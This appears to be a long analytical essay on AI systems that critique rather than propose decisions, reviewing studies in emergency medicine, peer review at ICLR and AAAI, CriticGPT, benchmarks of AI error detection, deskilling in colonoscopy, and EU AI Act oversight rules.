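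Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* reports that 55.8% of decisions were correct without AI, 56.3% with the summary alone and 64.4% with the summary and recommendations. These scores are low for yes-or-no questions, but the researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. After adjustment for differences between cases and providers, the odds ratio for a correct decision with the summary and recommendations was 1.80 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70) and 1.44 compared with the summary alone (0.96 to 2.14). The second interval includes 1, so the experiment did not establish that adding recommendations improved decisions more than the summary alone.

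The timing of the answers also casts doubt on the benefit of recommendations. Most providers settled on their final answers before the voice finished, when both AI displays were still showing only a summary. Of those early answers, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with only a summary. The recommendations, which nobody had seen yet, affected this gap only by later persuading some providers to change wrong early answers, which removed those answers from the count. Putting the changed answers back lowers the 64% only to about 62%, so the recommendations can't have caused most of the gap. Chance or easier cases may therefore explain much of the apparent benefit.

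### When the recommendation was wrong

Wrong recommendations did little to change providers' minds. The recommendation was wrong for 102 decisions, but in 31 of those the provider had moved on before it appeared. Of the other 71 decisions, 36 ended up right and 34 wrong, and in one the provider ran out of time.

Only 2 of the 34 wrong answers came from providers who had switched from a right one. In 26 cases the provider had chosen the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation, and in the other 6 the provider first answered after seeing it. Providers abandoned a right answer in 2 of 31 cases, or 6%. This rate of over-reliance is low, probably because most providers had already made up their minds.

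Correct recommendations also changed few minds. Providers who had already chosen a wrong answer corrected it in 15 of 66 cases (23%). Following every recommendation would have raised the share of correct decisions to 75%, but the researchers had not told providers how accurate the system was. Twelve providers said they ignored the recommendations.

Other experiments had more encouraging results for AI that gives information without a recommendation. Reicherts and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and others in which an AI told pilots about constraints at nearby airports instead of recommending an airport. The pilots accepted this support more readily than recommendations and over-relied on it less, though combining the two led to faster decisions. HospiMedica's *AI Analysis of EMS Calls Aids Pediatric Trauma Decision-Making* reports on a language model that condensed transcripts of ambulance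 calls by about 80%. Seeing its output tripled the odds that clinicians would correct a wrong first decision. To judge the overall benefit, we would also need to know how often it led them to abandon a right one.

### How separate pieces of information change a decision

Many AI displays contain several kinds of information, and each can affect a decision differently. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues call these pieces of information "reasoning cues" in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026). They designed eight types for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cues included unusual features of the case, risk predictions, what other clinicians had done, and a recommended treatment. They then observed and interviewed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using the cues on difficult cases.

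Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in the case, some led them to consider alternatives, and some led them to prefer a particular plan. Measuring only whether a physician accepted the AI's advice would miss the first two effects. A physician who considers an alternative and rejects it for a good reason has used the information well, even though the plan stays the same.

The cues also show how easily the designs overlap. One display showed the predicted risk that a patient would need a second drug under the treatment the physician selected, which resembles a critique because the output depends on the physician's plan. Another showed how often clinicians had given each treatment to similar patients, but not how those patients fared. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* acknowledges that physicians could treat the most common choice as a recommendation. Removing the word "recommended"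 from a screen may therefore do little to prevent over-reliance.

Physicians in the study valued cues that suited their current goal and added to what they already knew. This helps explain why accurate advice can be useless to an expert, since advice is often most accurate in easy cases. The study explored how physicians reasoned but did not establish which cues led to better treatment.

### The argument for evaluative AI

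Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes a general case against building decision aids around recommendations. Miller describes two imaginary friends with good judgement, Bluster, who always gives an answer and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are planning and gives evidence for and against it. At a talk, more than 100 people preferred Prudence and three preferred Bluster. This isn't strong evidence about software, since the audience had only heard a description. Reicherts' participants, who had used both kinds of assistant, were almost evenly split, with 11 preferring RecommendAI and 10 preferring ExtendAI.

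Miller starts from experiments in which people ignored good recommendations or followed bad ones. Explaining the recommendations often didn't help, partly because people paid little attention to the explanations. An explanation also usually justifies the machine's choice, so it is of little use to someone considering a different option. Miller adds that a recommendation takes away some of the person's control over which options to explore.

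Miller's other main premise comes from research suggesting that experts use intuition to find a few likely options and then test them against the evidence. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. This supports helping people test their ideas, although the better trainees may simply have been more skilled.

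Miller concludes that a decision aid should provide evidence for and against the options a person is considering, and calls this evaluative AI. For a skin lesion, the system might narrow seven possible diagnoses to three and let the doctor choose one to examine. If the doctor chose basal cell carcinoma, the system might list bleeding and scarring as evidence for it and itching as evidence against. The system mostly critiques, because it responds to the doctor's hypothesis, but it also makes a limited proposal when it narrows the list. If the shortened list omits the right diagnosis, the doctor may overlook it.

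Miller recognizes a serious risk that people who pay little attention to explanations will not pay attention to evidence either. Miller hopes people will pay attention to the evidence because they control what they see and the process suits how they already think.

### Tests of evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 lay people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw that evidence without the prediction. A third saw no prediction but could select each of the three prices to see the evidence for and against it. The researchers calculated the strength of each piece of evidence as follows:

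```
weight of evidence = log( P(feature | this price) / P(feature | other prices) )
```

For example, if a location is four times as common among high-priced houses as among the others, the ratio is 4 and the weight is positive, so the location is evidence for a high price. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which means the location is evidence against a high price.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for all three prices |
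|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| Total time | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. People who saw evidence for all three prices did significantly better on it than either other group and took no longer. But the evidence came from the same model as the predictions, so it could also mislead people. In a follow-up experiment, the evidence for one house pointed to the wrong price, and everyone who saw evidence for all three prices chose that price.

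The result also depends on how often the model is wrong, which was half the time in this experiment. Showing people evidence for all three prices instead of a prediction reduced their agreement with the model by 20.6 percentage points when it was wrong and by 6.6 points when it was right. If those effects stayed the same for a better model, showing the prediction would lead to more correct answers once the model's error rate fell below about 24%. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because people who avoid the model's wrong answer can still choose the other wrong price.

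*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested a model with an error rate of 25%. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each stranger, such as age and education, and one of five kinds of support.

| Support | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
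| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| All the evidence, no recommendation | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

Participants with evaluative AI had to click to see the evidence for and against a high income. They had the worst average score, only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. People who saw only a recommendation had the best average score. The overall differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for recommendations, but it doesn't support evaluative AI.

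Only 57 of the 91 people with evaluative AI opened all the evidence, which supports Miller's worry about attention. The two experiments also agree more than they first seem to, because Le's figures imply almost no difference between showing people evidence and showing them a prediction when the model is wrong 25% of the time. This agreement may be a coincidence, since the tasks and displays differed.

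Neither experiment fully tested Miller's proposal, which is meant for consequential decisions by people with relevant expertise. Both used lay people, who had only a bonus of a few pounds at stake.

### The cost of explaining a plan

Asking people to write out their reasoning can take much longer than showing them evidence. Participants took 8.9 minutes longer with ExtendAI than with RecommendAI, and they spent 8.4 minutes writing their plans. They started trading slightly sooner after receiving ExtendAI's response than after receiving RecommendAI's. They rated ExtendAI as only slightly more demanding, scoring it 57.0 on a standard workload questionnaire compared with 52.5 for RecommendAI.

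Some participants found the writing annoying or had trouble putting their strategy into words, while others said it made them think more carefully. Several suggested ways to reduce the work, such as entering trades by clicking and adding one line of reasoning for each.

An AI critic can also use something people already know how to write. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) gave complex cases to 12 clinicians. Seven used a language model however they liked, mostly to look up facts or confirm what they already thought. The researchers asked the other five to write a note to a specialist and then give it to the model, and these clinicians engaged more deeply with its answers. The groups were tiny and the second had closer guidance, so the note may not have been the only reason.

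When time is short, even a brief delay can justify preferring a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and others in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw a recommendation before deciding rather than afterwards. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions where the person has time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers. A clinician in Nairobi with ten minutes for each patient would rarely have time to write out a plan, as ExtendAI requires.

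## Language models as critics of peer reviews and code

Peer reviewers already write down their verdict and their reasons, so an AI can critique their reasoning without asking for the extra writing that ExtendAI needed. In late 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, tested this in a randomized trial on thousands of reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

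### Private comments on reviews at ICLR

About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could send comments that only the reviewer and the conference organizers saw. It looked for criticisms too vague for the authors to act on, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms or see the reviewer's scores. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

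Five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the comments. Two separately read the paper and the review and drafted comments. A third merged the two lists, a fourth removed comments that were inaccurate, unclear or nitpicking, and a fifth matched each remaining comment to a passage in the review. Automated tests then checked the result. If it failed, the whole process ran once more, and after a second failure the reviewer received no comments.

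One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the system flagged a table of Llama 2 results in the paper, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

The system rarely told reviewers that they had overlooked something, because it had to quote the paper before doing so. This rule reduced false objections but made the system miss more errors. The great majority of its comments asked the reviewer to be more specific. The trial therefore mainly tested whether a critic can improve how reviewers express their judgements, and it provides little evidence about whether a critic can correct those judgements.

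The conference received 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for comments, and 18,946 received them. Of the others, 2,692 needed no comments and 829 had comments that failed the tests.

| | Selected for comments | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised | 26.6% of those who received comments | 9.4% |
| Average words added to the review | 21 | 7 |
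| Average length of authors' replies, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to them, in words | 116 | 110 |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The 17-percentage-point gap in revisions is slightly too large, because the 26.6% figure excludes reviews already good enough to need no comments. If those reviewers revised no more often than the control group, the revision rate for everyone selected was between 22% and 24%, and the gap was 13 to 14.5 points, which is still a clear effect.

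Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the 69,836 comments (17.5%), according to a language model's count. Clinicians in Nairobi followed about three quarters of AI Consult's red alerts at least in part, but those alerts interrupted visits in progress.

The evidence on quality is favourable but limited. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which were revised, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received. Some reviewers in the control group revised their reviews unprompted, and those reviews may also have improved, but nobody compared them with their originals. The revised reviews were also longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which length influenced how people judged reviews.

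The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. With about a third of the papers in the control group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.3 percentage points lower to 3.3 higher, so the trial does not rule out a small effect. Even a higher acceptance rate would not have shown that the conference made better decisions.

The trial did not measure how often the comments were wrong. The automated tests checked whether a comment was constructive, was addressed to the reviewer, did more than repeat the review and had the right format, but not whether it was true.

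Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. Fourteen of the 51 agreed that some of the feedback was inappropriate. One reviewer had asked for an additional experiment and explained why, and the AI suggested also asking the authors why they hadn't run it. Several reviewers found the comments too generic. Some felt that their work was finished once they had submitted the review. Penda had the same problem when feedback reached clinicians after they had told the patient the plan.

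More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They may have had less to fix or been less willing to take advice. The survey can't separate these explanations. Its participants were also unusually keen, since 57% had revised their reviews.

### Reviews that the AI wrote itself

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence went further for its 2026 meeting and had an AI write its own review of each of 22,977 papers. The AI review was clearly labeled, gave no score and appeared beside at least two human reviews. It gave authors a critique of their paper, but it gave the human reviewers a second opinion rather than a critique of their reviews, which the AI had not read.

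In an optional survey, authors and committee members rated the AI's reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. The AI was rated worse for overemphasizing minor issues, making technical errors of its own and giving unhelpful suggestions. Of the committee members who responded, 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 46.6% thought it had found something a human would have struggled to catch.

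In the AAAI survey, only 13.8% of those asked said the AI's review had changed their evaluation of the paper. This isn't directly comparable with the 26.6% at ICLR, because most of the ICLR revisions clarified a judgement without changing it. The AAAI figure also depends on what people remembered and chose to report. The survey drew about 2,000 responses about the AI's reviews, from a small share of the people who read them.

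Every paper received an AI review, so the pilot cannot show whether the reviews affected which papers got in. A randomized experiment at NeurIPS 2026, another machine learning conference, is better suited to that kind of question. It assigns reviewers to work without AI, with a language model they can use as they like, or with a model and structured guidance. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which group each reviewer was in.

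### CriticGPT

Research on training language models to write critiques originally aimed to help people check the work of other language models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) showed a model's critiques to people looking for flaws in AI answers. These people found more flaws of every severity in about the same time per answer, though the largest increase was in minor flaws.

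Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that takes a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the lines it flags as faulty and explains what is wrong with them. To train it, the researchers paid programmers to create code with known bugs.

1. A programmer took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had just found it in a code review.
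2. The programmer checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This kept the bugs from being too easy.
3. The same programmer rated several critiques of the altered code, including one made from their own description of the bug.
4. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model would score highly.

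Programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own bugs, and more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs. The difference makes sense, since a person had already caught each of ChatGPT's own bugs before the test, so these were all bugs that people can find. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per task, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that better reviewers surely exist.

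CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but included more imaginary or trivial ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques with CriticGPT and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for length. They did not know which balance was best, because that depends on how much a false objection harms the reader.

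Human reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques struck a better balance between thoroughness and accuracy than the model did alone at any setting. The edited critiques were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks. They were also much more thorough than critiques written by people working alone, though they contained more invented problems.

The researchers then ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first human rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it flagged a problem, people who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. The other objections, about three quarters of the total, did not expose a serious problem. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. However,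 the 24% covers only answers that the model had flagged, and the critiques may have led some raters to give lower scores.

### From an AI's code to a person's plan

CriticGPT critiques ChatGPT's code, but for the human reviewer it works more like an AI that proposes. It drafts the code review, and the reviewer accepts, edits or deletes each comment. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own. This explains why reviewers working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone but were no more thorough. Reviewers who started from its draft probably also missed the bugs it had missed.

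CriticGPT's error rates may not hold for critiques of people's plans, because people make different mistakes than models do. Shi and colleagues found that two models tend to fail on the same questions more often than a person and a model do, so a model might catch a larger share of a person's errors than of another model's. But CriticGPT learned from code that ChatGPT wrote, which could make it worse at spotting typically human mistakes.

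CriticGPT's users also differed from a plan's author because they were checking somebody else's code and had no reason to defend it. A plan's author can check an objection against their own reasons, as AIDA's users could, but may also resist a correct one, as some ICLR reviewers did. If the author argues back, sycophancy may lead the critic to drop an objection it should have kept.

Finally, the main tests used code known to contain a bug, so they don't show how often CriticGPT would object to sound code. That rate matters a great deal when most plans are sound, as hospital drug alerts showed. The tradeoff between missed errors and false objections should carry over to people's plans, but the rates need to be measured again on those plans.

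### Missed errors in 2026

Most recent measurements use scientific papers instead of code. Researchers plant errors in papers, ask an AI for a review and count how many of the errors it mentions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on errors of varying severity in mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, and Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on altered papers from the previous year's conference.

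The table also includes a test on errors that authors really made. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used faulty equations and proofs from papers that were later corrected or retracted. "Simple prompt" means the best result from asking a model once for a review. Zubeldia and colleagues did this with a one-sentence prompt. Their best result on machine learning papers also came from a single request, to GPT-5.5, but with 978 lines of instructions.

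| Errors | Caught with a simple prompt | Caught by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| 177 planted in astrophysics papers (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 60.5% | 70.6% |
| 180 planted in machine learning papers (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Planted in papers from eight fields (Nguyen and colleagues) | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| 783 planted in AAAI papers (Biswas and colleagues) | 42.9% | 63.9% |
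| 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science (Jayaram and colleagues) | 55.2% | 89.7% |

The best systems therefore missed between 10% and 36% of the errors. The 89.7% figure is the most relevant to critiques of people's work, but it represents 26 of 29 errors found, with a confidence interval from about 74% to 96%. The corrections were also public, so the model's training data may have included some of them.

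The choice of model can matter more than the prompt. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Small models have done poorly in tests. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best method used a model with 8 billion parameters and found 27% of planted errors in findings, results and conclusions.

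Some systems also find errors but leave them out of the final review. The part of the AAAI system that assessed a paper's significance caught 53% of the errors planted there, but only 45% made it into the final review. Condensing a critique reduces nitpicking, but it evidently also removes some correct objections.

Omissions seem especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting necessary information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. TraumaTIQ's misses were also concentrated among omissions.

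Pooling several models catches more errors because they miss different ones, but someone has to read all the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and the eleven systems listed made 3,641 between them, or 364 per paper before removing duplicates. In a simple example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run of a model lists ten possible faults and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, so ten runs leave the author with about 100 claims to check for one important error.

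### False objections in 2026

False objections are harder to count because a real paper may contain errors that nobody planted, and Litvak did not try to count them. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, notes that SPOT, the collection from which Jayaram and colleagues took their 29 errors, counts every unlisted finding as false, though at least one was a real error. SPOT's precision score can therefore understate the share of objections that are true.

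Zubeldia and colleagues had the systems review unaltered papers, then used AI judges and software checks to assess each clear objection. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were plainly false. The rate for their own system, Skepthical, was 2.8% in astrophysics, or about three false objections across 15 papers, and 4.0% in machine learning, or about four across 15 papers. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, which caught the most errors in machine learning, made nine false objections.

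These rates are probably too low. The procedure set aside objections that were tentative or open to interpretation and counted ambiguous cases separately. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical objections, which may have favoured Skepthical. Even so, the leading systems as a group were weakest on mathematics, where 30% of their objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

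Authors who received AI critiques of their own drafts reported more problems with accuracy. Google's Paper Assistant Tool reviewed over 4,700 papers before authors submitted them to two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). In a survey, only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The tool ran on an older model than the ones Zubeldia and colleagues tested. STOC papers consist largely of proofs, so the lower STOC figure fits the finding about mathematics.

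Yet over 90% of both groups found the feedback mostly or very helpful, and 35.4% of the ICML authors said it had exposed a theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". A false objection wastes some of an author's time, but an uncaught error can ruin the paper, so authors may reasonably put up with a critic that is often wrong. Satisfied authors may also have been more likely to respond. Users of OpenAIReview, the open-source system that did best in Nguyen and colleagues' test, were less enthusiastic. They liked 59% of the comments they voted on and most often complained about false objections and nitpicks.

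A critic can also find a real error but give it too little weight. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), language models reviewed papers with five planted wrong numbers. They often quoted the wrong numbers in their reviews but lowered their scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. A conference that used only the scores would lose most of the benefit of the critiques.

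## Who controls the decision

Perry Miller and Gertner argued that doctors would accept a critic because it left them in charge. The person chooses the goal and makes the first plan, and the critic can only object to it. But a critic that keeps objecting until only one plan is left has in effect chosen that plan, even if it never proposed anything.

### Choosing a plan by objecting to the others

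Suppose a treatment plan consists of ten choices with two options each, such as whether to operate and which of two drugs to give. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, possible plans. Information theory measures a choice among equally likely options in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. An AI that names one of the 1,024 plans conveys 10 bits. A critic that can only object or stay silent conveys at most 1 bit per round on average, so one round leaves most of the decision to the person.

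Now suppose the critic comments on the ten choices one at a time, and the person reverses a choice whenever the critic objects. After ten rounds, every choice is the one the critic prefers. The final plan would be the same whatever plan the person started with.

People don't accept every objection, but a critic can make up for that by repeating the ones they reject. Suppose a person's first plan differs from the critic's preferred plan in five of the ten choices, and the person accepts each objection 75% of the time. After one round of objections to those five choices, there is a 24% chance that the plan exactly matches the critic's. If the critic repeats each rejected objection up to two more times, and the person is as likely to accept it each time, the chance rises to 92%.

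The form of the comments matters too.

| Form of comment | Possible comments | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Object, or stay silent | 2 | 1 bit |
| Object to one of the ten choices, or stay silent | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Mark every choice that seems wrong | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Name a whole plan | 1,024 | 10 bits |

A full list of objections can therefore convey as much as a proposal, because each choice here has only two options and rejecting one amounts to recommending the other. If the plan had five choices with four options each, there would still be 1,024 possible plans, but marking the wrong choices would convey at most 5 bits, because each objection would leave three options open.

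A critic also leaves more of the decision to the person if it accepts many different plans. If 64 of the 1,024 plans are sound and the critic accepts all of them, its objections supply at most 4 of the 10 bits needed to choose a plan, and the person supplies at least 6. A critic that accepts only its own plan can supply all 10. TraumaTIQ's designers wanted it to accept many plans, but the program recognized few alternatives to its own.

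### What protects the person's control, and what it costs

Limiting the number of rounds protects the person's control but may leave errors uncorrected. In the earlier error model, one round of objections reduces errors from 20% to 9.6%. If the critic repeats each rejected objection once, and the person is as likely to accept it the second time, errors fall to 7.9%. A third round raises them to 8.2%, because the person has already accepted nearly all the correct objections and is now mostly accepting false ones. With unlimited rounds, the person eventually accepts every objection and the error rate reaches 12%, the same as with a veto. A two-round limit therefore also gives the fewest errors in this example, though real people may grow more stubborn or tired with each repetition.

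When a critic gives reasons that the person can check, the person can more easily reject a bad objection. But checking takes time, and a critic that is allowed to raise only well-supported objections will miss more errors. The ICLR system missed more errors because of its rule about quoting the paper.

Withholding alternatives is probably the restriction that most reduces a critic's usefulness. A person who learns only that a plan is faulty may not know how to fix it, as one of ExtendAI's users complained. But a critic that attaches a complete alternative plan can convey all 10 bits at once. A reasonable compromise would be to show the alternative only after the person has tried to revise the plan.

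### When the critic stays silent

An AI's silence about a choice also influences people, because they may read it as approval. In the ten-choice example, that silence conveys as much as an objection would.

A person can reasonably be somewhat more confident in a plan when the critic doesn't object to it. With the error model's invented values, 20% of first plans are flawed, compared with 5.3% of the plans that draw no objection. The shared blind spots described earlier raise the second figure to 8.9%, and the person can't tell from the critic's silence how many blind spots the two share. AI Consult shows approval explicitly with a green check mark, but physicians found errors in many of the treatments that had one.

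*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses cases in which a clinician and an AI agree and are both wrong. It calls this "false confirmation", a term borrowed from another group, and warns that it can strengthen the clinician's belief in a mistake. An AI that critiques plans could reduce the risk by listing what it has checked, so that people don't take its silence about everything else as approval.

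### Whether people feel in control

Someone who makes ten small revisions in response to an AI's critiques might feel that the final plan is their own, even if the critiques determined all of it. Psychologists call the feeling of being the author of one's actions the *sense of agency*. Researchers have seldom measured it in people who use decision aids. People who tried both ExtendAI and RecommendAI rated how much each decision was their own, and the ratings did not differ meaningfully between the two tools.

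*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a more detailed test but has no results because the researchers were still collecting data. Medical students and clinicians in Milan diagnose five cases with a single AI recommendation and then five with two competing diagnoses. Depending on the participant, the competing diagnoses come from one system that presents both or from two systems that argue against each other. Participants then rate 22 statements about the AI's influence, their ownership of the decisions and their responsibility for them.

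Every participant gets the single recommendation first, so practice or tiredness could explain a difference between the formats. Neither format responds to a plan the participant has already made, so the results will be only indirect evidence about AI that critiques plans. One statement is about whether participants would have made essentially the same decisions without the AI, which people can't easily know. A study of AI critiques could check their answers because it would record their first plans.

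### Whether skills survive

A person who can no longer plan well alone is also poorly equipped to reject an AI's advice. This loss of unaided ability after working with an aid is called *deskilling*, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it among clinicians in only one study.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI that marked suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

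In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Both figures are for colonoscopies without AI. Fortune's article on the study, Rogelberg (2025), *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, wrongly gives 28.4% as the detection rate with AI and reports that the doctors then lost access to it. The doctors were in fact still using it on other days, when they found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies. They therefore found adenomas less often with AI than they had before it was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance.

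Deskilling could explain why both later rates were lower, but so could a change in patients or working conditions. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń's team still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89), but did not adjust for workload. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the decline was probably mostly in the detection of less dangerous growths.

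A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
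| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for detection after using AI compared with before was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is evidence against a lasting drop as large as the Polish one, although the two studies measured detection differently. But AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some deskilling.

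Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in Poland may be temporary, affecting doctors while they alternate between working with and without AI. Nobody has tested this, but it would reconcile the two results.

In both studies, the AI pointed out growths while the doctor was still looking, so it was proposing rather than critiquing. There seems to be no comparable study of AI that critiques. Such AI should do less damage to planning skills, since the person still has to plan, and they may even learn from its objections. The fall in red alerts at Penda could be an example of such learning.

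An AI critic could also make people careless, because they expect it to catch their mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which detection fell significantly when physicians expected AI support. In the error model, this carelessness does more harm when the AI critiques than when it proposes, because critiquing depends more on the person's plan. If the share of flawed plans that people make on their own rises from 20% to about 23% in both designs, critiquing loses its small lead over proposing.

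A hospital whose AI critiques doctors' plans might notice a change in how well they plan on their own, because it could track errors in their first plans over the years. If the AI proposed the plans instead, the hospital would have to remove it for a while to find out.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

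An AI that proposes plans easily fits this wording because the person can reject its plan. But the right to reject a plan doesn't ensure good oversight, as the pilots who accepted the flight planner's poor route were free to reject it.

A critic with a soft stop also meets the requirement that people can override it, whereas a hard stop would need some way around it. Switching a critic off is also fairly safe, since the person already has a plan. Missed errors are a harder problem, because the critic raises no objection for the person to consider or override. Somebody would have to review a sample of the plans the critic had passed to notice that it was missing errors.

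The Article 6 exemption for systems that improve completed human work could free some AI critics from these duties, but it covers only uses on the act's high-risk list. It would not apply to a medical critic that counts as high-risk because it is a device requiring outside assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to be involved. According to a summary by the software company Airia, a system that flags inconsistencies or checks for errors may qualify, but one that offers a "substantially different solution" is replacing the person's work. An AI critic that adds its own plan to an objection could therefore lose the exemption.

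The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. This rule covers combined systems rather than repeated objections from one critic, but it addresses the same danger, that small influences can add up.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Ethicists have proposed different rules for a clinician who disagrees with an AI. Pozzi and colleagues group them into three positions: the clinician should defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another physician. They reject all three as general rules because each assumes that one side must prevail.

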